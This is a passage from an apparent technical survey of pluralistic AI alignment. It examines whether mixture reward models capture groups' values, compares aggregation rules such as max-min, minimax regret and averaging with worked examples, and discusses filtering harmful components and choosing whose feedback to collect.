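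Annotators who answer inconsistently can look like a group with its own values. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than more consistent ones. An algorithm could fit a component to the less consistent annotators, and a developer might describe it as the view of people who are relaxed about harm. Low ratings alone would not show that these annotators hold that view. Part of the association between consistency and higher ratings may also be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

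Asking people the same question again would expose non-attitudes but not differences in how people understand the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. If each applies their own definition consistently, a mixture model would recover real and stable components that represent three definitions of a word, and clearer instructions might remove them.

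### Preferences as evidence of values

Even if a component represents a group of people with firm and consistent preferences, it may not represent their values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it generally doesn't, because a preference is only an ordering of options. People construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty or health, which are reasons for an ordering.

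The difference matters most when a model is used on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose two people both prefer short answers, one out of impatience and the other because padding in long answers tends to hide uncertainty. They make the same choices in the training data and belong to the same component. On a medical question where the short answer leaves out an important doubt, they would prefer different answers. That disagreement can't be predicted from a component that records only their past preferences.

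Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a reward function could represent everything someone values. A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. But people sometimes face choices between goods that they can't put on one scale. The paper's example is someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may not prefer either option, and may not consider them equal either, since a small improvement to one wouldn't make them prefer it.

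They propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs those evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. Comparisons record only the decision. Adding more components would not fix this, because each one is still a single reward function that already includes the weighing.

Developers could respond by counting only considered preferences and excluding choices made in haste or under a misunderstanding. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reviews several such corrections in economics and argues that each relies on ideas from outside the preference framework to decide which choices count. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the criticism to pluralist methods, arguing that even these treat preferences, and the values behind them, as static and uniform.

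The best case for relying on choices comes from defenders of revealed preference theory in economics. In the relevant version of the theory, a preference is just a pattern in what someone chooses, so there is no need to look for a mental state behind it.

A standard objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) describes Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. If we inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful, we would predict Sam's next meal badly. Annotators can make the same kind of mistake. An annotator who thought Jacob Zuma was still president of South Africa could have preferred the outdated answer in the PRISM example even if they cared only about accuracy.

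Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists must take some account of a person's mind to describe the options, for example by saying that Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado, but can still understand the preference between those options as a pattern of behavior. A second objection is that a pattern in choices can't explain those same choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work by unifying many choices, without identifying a cause.

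Beck rejects these defenses but retells an example from Thoma that helps in thinking about components. Someone drinks coffee on an ordinary day and tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. To describe this as one consistent preference, an economist has to include the circumstances in the options, such as "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". Thoma points out that people rarely form such detailed preferences in their heads, and that they just like coffee and sometimes want to stay calm.

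A fitted reward function is detailed in this way, because it scores every response to every prompt. If Thoma is right, a component can summarize people's choices well even if nobody holds the preferences in it. That supports using components to predict choices, which is often all a developer needs, but not calling them values. In the example, the person's values are closer to liking coffee and wanting to stay calm, and the detailed ordering leaves both out.

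Choices are still evidence of values, because values influence them. The strength of that evidence depends on whether people understood the options, had a view about them, and could express that view by choosing one. Researchers can check all three, but only by collecting data other than the choices.

### Tests for a component

A component should pass at least three tests before anyone calls it a group's values. The first is stability. Researchers can fit the same mixture several times from different random starting points, match the components by how they score a set of new responses, and check whether the same components reappear. They can also fit four components instead of three. A component that represents a real group should stay largely the same.

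Existing results give little reason to think that a component stands for anyone's values. EM's results depend on its starting point, and blends of LoRe's shared functions can make the same predictions as the originals. MiCRo's accuracy was similar over a range of K, but its components may still have differed. The algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* recovered the right groups, but only with simulated annotators and a known number of groups.

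Stability also doesn't show that a component represents a group, because MiCRo's entropy term favors even weights and could select the same wrong description of a population every time. A useful control would be to randomly reassign the choices on each pair among the people who judged it, which keeps every overall percentage but removes any consistency in each person's choices. A component that represents a group should then stop helping to predict a person's other choices. If it helps just as much as before, it probably represents an attribute, a type of situation or noise.

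The second test is whether a method can predict choices by new people and on new topics. LoRe has the clearest success with real people. It beat a single reward function by 10 points on PRISM participants outside its training data. Those participants wrote their own prompts, so many of their choices probably involved new topics too. But LoRe gives each person a blend of its functions, so this result shows that people differ in predictable ways but doesn't show that any one function represents a group.

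The evidence for other methods is weaker. VPL and PAL did worse than a single reward model on PersonalRewardBench, and EM-DPO's test questions on national opinion only reworded its training questions. Chawla and colleagues predicted choices between new pairs, but the pairs contained the same 50 items as the training pairs. A stricter test would fit components to people's choices about, say, religion and family, then use each person's weights to predict their choices about the environment.

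The third test, recognition, is whether the people a component is meant to represent agree that it describes them, which requires a description they can read. The method in *From Weights to Words* produces one for individuals. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in a set of decisions, then condenses those reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as how much someone values privacy. After each choice, the system shows the person what it has inferred, and the person can correct it.

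Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Restricting the preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of held-out choices, and participants' corrections improved them further. In direct comparisons, participants preferred the profiles the method inferred and rated its predictions more accurate.

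The method passes a form of recognition test and predicts new choices by the same people, but it describes individuals and doesn't fit group components. Most of the main tests of MiCRo and EM-DPO used rating scales or simulated users, so there was nobody to ask whether a component reflected their values. With real annotators, researchers could find the people with the most weight on a component and show them its description alongside that of a different component, as a decoy. People readily accept vague or flattering descriptions of themselves, so their agreement would mean little unless they also rejected the decoy.

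## Turning several reward functions into one system's behaviour

Even if an algorithm recovered every group's reward function correctly, a developer would still have to decide what the system should do when groups want different answers. There are several rules for deciding this, and they can produce different behavior from the same reward functions.

### Five rules for three groups

Suppose half the residents of a city want broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. The table shows each group's reward for three answers, each arguing for one of these positions. A group's regret is its reward for its favorite answer minus its reward for the answer it gets.

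| Answer | Broad group (50%) | Exemptions group (30%) | No-change group (20%) | Average reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion | 6 | 3 | −1 | 3.7 | −1 | 3 |
| Expansion with exemptions | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 2 |
| No change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 4 |

Maximizing average reward selects broad expansion. The rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* maximizes the lowest reward of any group, so it selects no change. The second step of EM-DPO, the method of Chidambaram and colleagues, minimizes the largest regret, which is the gap between a group's reward and the highest reward that group could have had. This favors exemptions. The last two rules disagree because the no-change group gives no answer a reward above 2. Max-min therefore selects that group's favorite, while the regret rule takes into account that even its favorite would give it a reward of at most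 2.

A system can also pick a component at random, in proportion to its weight, and give that group's favorite answer, which is distributional pluralism. Or it can show everyone all three answers, as in Overton pluralism. The next table ignores the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Rule | Behavior | Broad group | Exemptions group | No-change group | Average reward | Largest regret |
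|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Broad expansion | 6 | 3 | −1 | 3.7 | 3 |
| Max-min | No change | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Smallest largest regret | Exemptions 75% of the time, broad 25% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Sampling by weight | Broad 50%, exemptions 30%, no change 20% | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Several answers | All three, and the user chooses | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 | 0 |

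Offering all three answers does best on every measure, but only if people are willing to read them all, and it doesn't help when the system has to take a single action. Sampling gives every group its favorite some of the time, but half of the answers the no-change group sees are arguments for the policy it likes least.

### Results for the worst-case rules

At each training step, the algorithm in *MaxMin-RLHF* finds the reward function with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that reward. In a test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% wanted short ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both positive and short. Training on a single reward function produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that met both preferences.

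A larger test used three pairs of simulated groups, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original. When the majority was ten times the size of the minority, a single reward function won 45% to 46% of the time for the minority, compared with 56% to 60% for max-min. However, the max-min reward models appear to have been trained on evenly split groups. A single reward function also trained on an even split trailed max-min by only 2 to 8 points for the same groups, a small difference for a test with 50 prompts.

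Chidambaram and colleagues measure regret against the specialized policy that EM-DPO trained for each component. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on the components and trains one shared policy with weighted DPO. Every few batches, it raises the weight of components with high regret, so comparisons from people in those components count for more. The table shows the largest regret of any component.

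| Method | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing the largest regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| One ordinary DPO policy | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Random choice among the specialized policies | 3.54 | 6.26 |

The method cut the largest regret by 46% on the opinion data and 17% on the personality data. Choosing a policy at random did worst, probably because it usually gave a component a policy trained for a different component. The method starts with equal weights on the components, so every person's comparisons count equally, as in ordinary DPO. Over the experiment's 20 rounds, a constant regret of 3 would multiply a component's weight by only about 1.8 relative to a component with no regret, so the reweighting was probably mild.

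These figures measure regret for the fitted components, not for the simulated people. The paper discusses the opinion results as if each component were a country, but its table lists them by component. In the personality data, the algorithm fitted four components to three types of user, so the rule protected at least one component that didn't correspond to a separate type.

### Which rules preference data can define

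Max-min's selection depends on the constant added to each group's rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 3 to all the no-change group's rewards would leave that group's choices the same, but max-min would select exemptions. Adding 10 to the rewards of both smaller groups would make it select broad expansion. Max-min can therefore select any of the three answers from the same comparisons. Average reward doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes every answer's average by the same amount.

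Proposition 3.1 of Shirali and colleagues makes this argument general. Let r be the list of all groups' rewards for a response, and let f be a rule that turns the list into one number. For any list of constants c, a well-defined policy requires

f(r₂ + c) − f(r₁ + c) = f(r₂) − f(r₁).

The gap must stay fixed, not just the order, because the gap determines how much more likely training makes one response than another. Choosing c = −r₁ shows that the gap depends only on r₂ − r₁, so f(r) − f(0) is additive, meaning that its value for the sum of two lists is the sum of its values for each. Under mild conditions such as continuity, f must therefore be affine, that is, a weighted sum of rewards plus a constant. This excludes Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' rewards together, as well as max-min.

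Regret avoids the problem because the constant cancels when we subtract one reward from another. But regret depends on a group's favorite answer as well as the answer it gets, so the proposition doesn't cover it, and adding an answer that the rule rejects can still change which answer is best. Suppose we add an answer that argues for banning all cars, with rewards of 8, −3 and −5. Its largest regret is 7, so the rule rejects it. But it becomes the broad group's favorite, which raises that group's regret for exemptions from 2 to 4. The best single answer then changes from exemptions to broad expansion, whose largest regret is still 3.

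Developers could fix max-min by measuring each group's gain over a baseline, but the choice of baseline would then settle much of the dispute. If the baseline is an answer chosen at random from the three, max-min selects exemptions. If the baseline is the argument for no change, max-min selects no change, because either kind of expansion would leave one group worse off than the baseline.

The proposition shows which objectives preference data can define, but not which of them are fair, because it allows any set of weights. Counting each no-change resident three times would make exemptions the best answer, with a weighted total of 3.8 against 3.3 for broad expansion. Shirali and colleagues treat equal weights as the natural choice but accept that aggregation is "inherently a social and policy question", and that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight. A society that wants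 a guaranteed minimum for everyone could reasonably reject the average and collect other data, such as judgments of whether an answer is acceptable, to supply the missing zero point.

### The rule hidden in anonymous training

Developers who pool everyone's comparisons also apply a rule for combining them, even if they never chose one. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that under their assumptions, a model trained with ordinary RLHF gives each person the same average benefit as a lottery that picks an annotator at random for each question and follows that person's choice.

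The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. When the training loss is at its minimum, each feature has the same average value in the model's choices as in the annotators' choices. Each person's benefit is a weighted sum of those averages, so it is also the same for both sets of choices. If people also choose without noise and each person is equally likely to judge any question, the lottery becomes a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides.

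A random dictatorship gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, because each person's report affects the outcome only if that person is picked to decide. Under a system that maximises average reward, people can get an outcome they prefer by exaggerating. If the no-change group chose exemptions over broad expansion 98% of the time instead of 88%, a learner could infer that the group's reward for broad expansion was −3 instead of −1. The average reward for broad expansion would then fall from 3.7 to 3.3, and the system would choose exemptions instead.

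But the lottery can be very inefficient. If a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, the lottery will usually follow the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the highest average reward can be arbitrarily large, though it was limited in the four datasets they tested.

The equivalence also requires the model to choose between responses according to the fitted probabilities. A policy trained with a small β gives the highest-scoring response nearly every time, which favors the majority more than a lottery would. Such a policy also brings back the incentive to misreport described earlier for Borda counts.

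Wojtowicz and colleagues instead propose maximizing average welfare while guaranteeing each person a minimum. They measure welfare relative to choosing at random, which removes the arbitrary constants. The solution maximizes a weighted average of people's welfare, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the residents' example, exemptions are the only answer that leaves every group at least as well off as a random answer would.

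In a test on 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, ordinary RLHF, a random dictatorship and maximising average welfare each left some people worse off than random choices would. The guarantee prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because of a small number of people. These people may have unusual values, or the method may have estimated their preferences badly.

### How many answers to offer

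In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) study how well a system can serve a population by offering k answers. They measure the chance that a random user likes at least one of the k answers as much as any single rival answer. The best general guarantee is k/(k + 1), which is one half with one answer, two thirds with two and three quarters with three.

A single policy sampled k times can achieve this. The argument uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit an answer and the user's favorite wins. If all the players use the same policy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time. If that policy is an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another answer, so any rival answer wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time against k answers from the policy.

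The answers have to differ for this to work. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the argument for broad expansion would win 54% of comparisons against the argument for exemptions and 72% against the argument for no change. The trained policy would therefore always produce the argument for broad expansion, even if asked for three answers.

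The guarantee depends on how many people prefer an answer, regardless of how strongly they feel. A system would have to offer five answers to ensure that the favorite of a 20% minority appears at least sometimes. Training a system to offer two or more answers also requires knowing how often people would pick each response from a larger set, which anonymous binary comparisons don't determine.

### When the components are wrong

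Suppose the algorithm also fits a spurious component, which represents nobody, with a weight of 5% and rewards of 0, −2 and −3 for broad expansion, exemptions and no change. Its reward for no change is the lowest in the table. Because max-min ignores weights, this component is enough to rule out no change, and max-min switches to broad expansion, the answer that the real no-change group likes least.

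The other rules limit the damage in different ways. The average rewards become 3.5, 3.1 and 1.8, so their order stays the same. Exemptions is still the single answer with the lowest maximum regret, but that would change if the spurious component's reward gap between broad expansion and exemptions, currently 2, were above 3. Sampling would produce the component's top-ranked answer about 5% of the time. If a system shows several answers, that answer could appear in every list, which is worse than sampling if it is harmful.

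Worst-case rules also fail to protect any group that the algorithm misses. If the no-change residents are assigned to the same component as a larger group, max-min uses only the reward function the two groups share. Fitting more components to avoid this increases the risk of a spurious veto.

Nonidentifiability also affects the rules. Anonymous comparisons couldn't distinguish a city where 60% of people support car-free streets and 40% oppose them from one where 20% support them and 80% are indifferent. The average rule gives the same answer in both cities, because the average reward gap is 0.4 in favor of expansion in each. Minimizing the largest regret would require an even mix of arguments for and against expansion in the divided city, but only the argument for expansion in the other. Averaging isn't safe in general, though, because other populations with identical comparisons have different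 averages.

### Removing harmful or unusual components

Some reward heads may be accurate and still harmful. In a mixture like the one in Shen and colleagues' MiCRo, a developer could test each head on pairs with a known harmful response, then mask any head that scores that response higher. Masking sets the head's weight to zero and rescales the others so they sum to 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the last head would leave 0.625 and 0.375.

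Masking works well only if the harmful preference is concentrated in one head. The fitting procedure doesn't ensure this, so several heads may each contain part of the preference. A head that favors dangerous answers may also represent people's reasonable dislike of needless refusals, so masking it would remove both.

Halpern and colleagues instead look for reward functions that are far from the population's views. A function's disagreement score is the probability that it ranks a random pair of responses differently from a random annotator. They call the function an outlier if its score is more than b times the lowest achievable score plus a margin of (b + 1)√ε, where ε is the mixture's calibration error. Theorem 3 states that, for b of at least 2, outliers have a total weight of at most 1/(b − 1). Removing them leaves an error of at most

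(√ε + 1/(b − 1))².

This guarantee is weak at realistic values. The average majority share was 84% for the Reddit summaries, so every reward function disagrees with at least 16% of judgments. If ε is 0.01 and b is 3, an outlier must disagree at least 88% of the time, and the typical error after removal could reach 60 percentage points. On MultiPref, where the average majority was 63%, no function could disagree often enough to be an outlier. Checking the total weight of the functions actually removed is more useful, since that weight also limits how far any predicted share can move.

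Disagreement also doesn't measure harm. If residents always choose according to their rewards, the no-change group's ranking disagrees with 70% of judgments, while each other group's disagrees with 30%. For a perfectly calibrated mixture with b = 2, the cutoff is 60%, so the no-change group, a fifth of the city, would count as outliers because they oppose a transport policy. Without them, the mixture would predict that everyone prefers either kind of expansion to no change.

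A harmful preference can also be popular. Movva and colleagues found that the strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was a dislike of refusals, even when refusing was the safe choice. A score based on agreement would tend to keep that preference.

Whoever sets the cutoff therefore decides which minority views the system can represent. Excluding a component as harmful requires a standard of harm from outside the comparisons and someone accountable for applying it. If a developer excludes a component only because few people share the preferences it represents, the system loses the minority views that pluralistic alignment is supposed to preserve. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer on highly contested issues, but they warn that neutral wording can hide bias and that frequent refusals make a system less useful.

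### Whose feedback to collect

The same choice between the average and the worst-off arises before training, when a developer decides whose preferences to ask about. Ding and colleagues define a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent them, whether the labels come from that person or an AI simulator. They prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave a group badly represented even when the budget could have met every group's needs. Weighting the groups suitably can fix this.

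Their method asks next about the comparison with the largest value of

expected gain in accuracy × the person's assigned weight × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

When ρ is 1, current accuracy doesn't affect priority. When ρ is −5, as in one of the team's main settings, a person whose accuracy is 0.6 gets about 4.2 times the priority of someone at 0.9, if the other terms are equal. As ρ falls further, the best allocation approaches max-min. In the ρ = −5 setting, the team also doubled the weight of a target group, which in practice the application's designer would choose.

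A person's true preferences are unknown before they are asked, so the method estimates the simulator's errors from the predictions of other language models. Suppose the simulator and the other models all predict a 95% chance that someone will prefer a response that person would always reject. The estimated error is then about 0.05, while the true error is 0.90. People whose preferences every model gets wrong in the same way would therefore be among the last to be asked.
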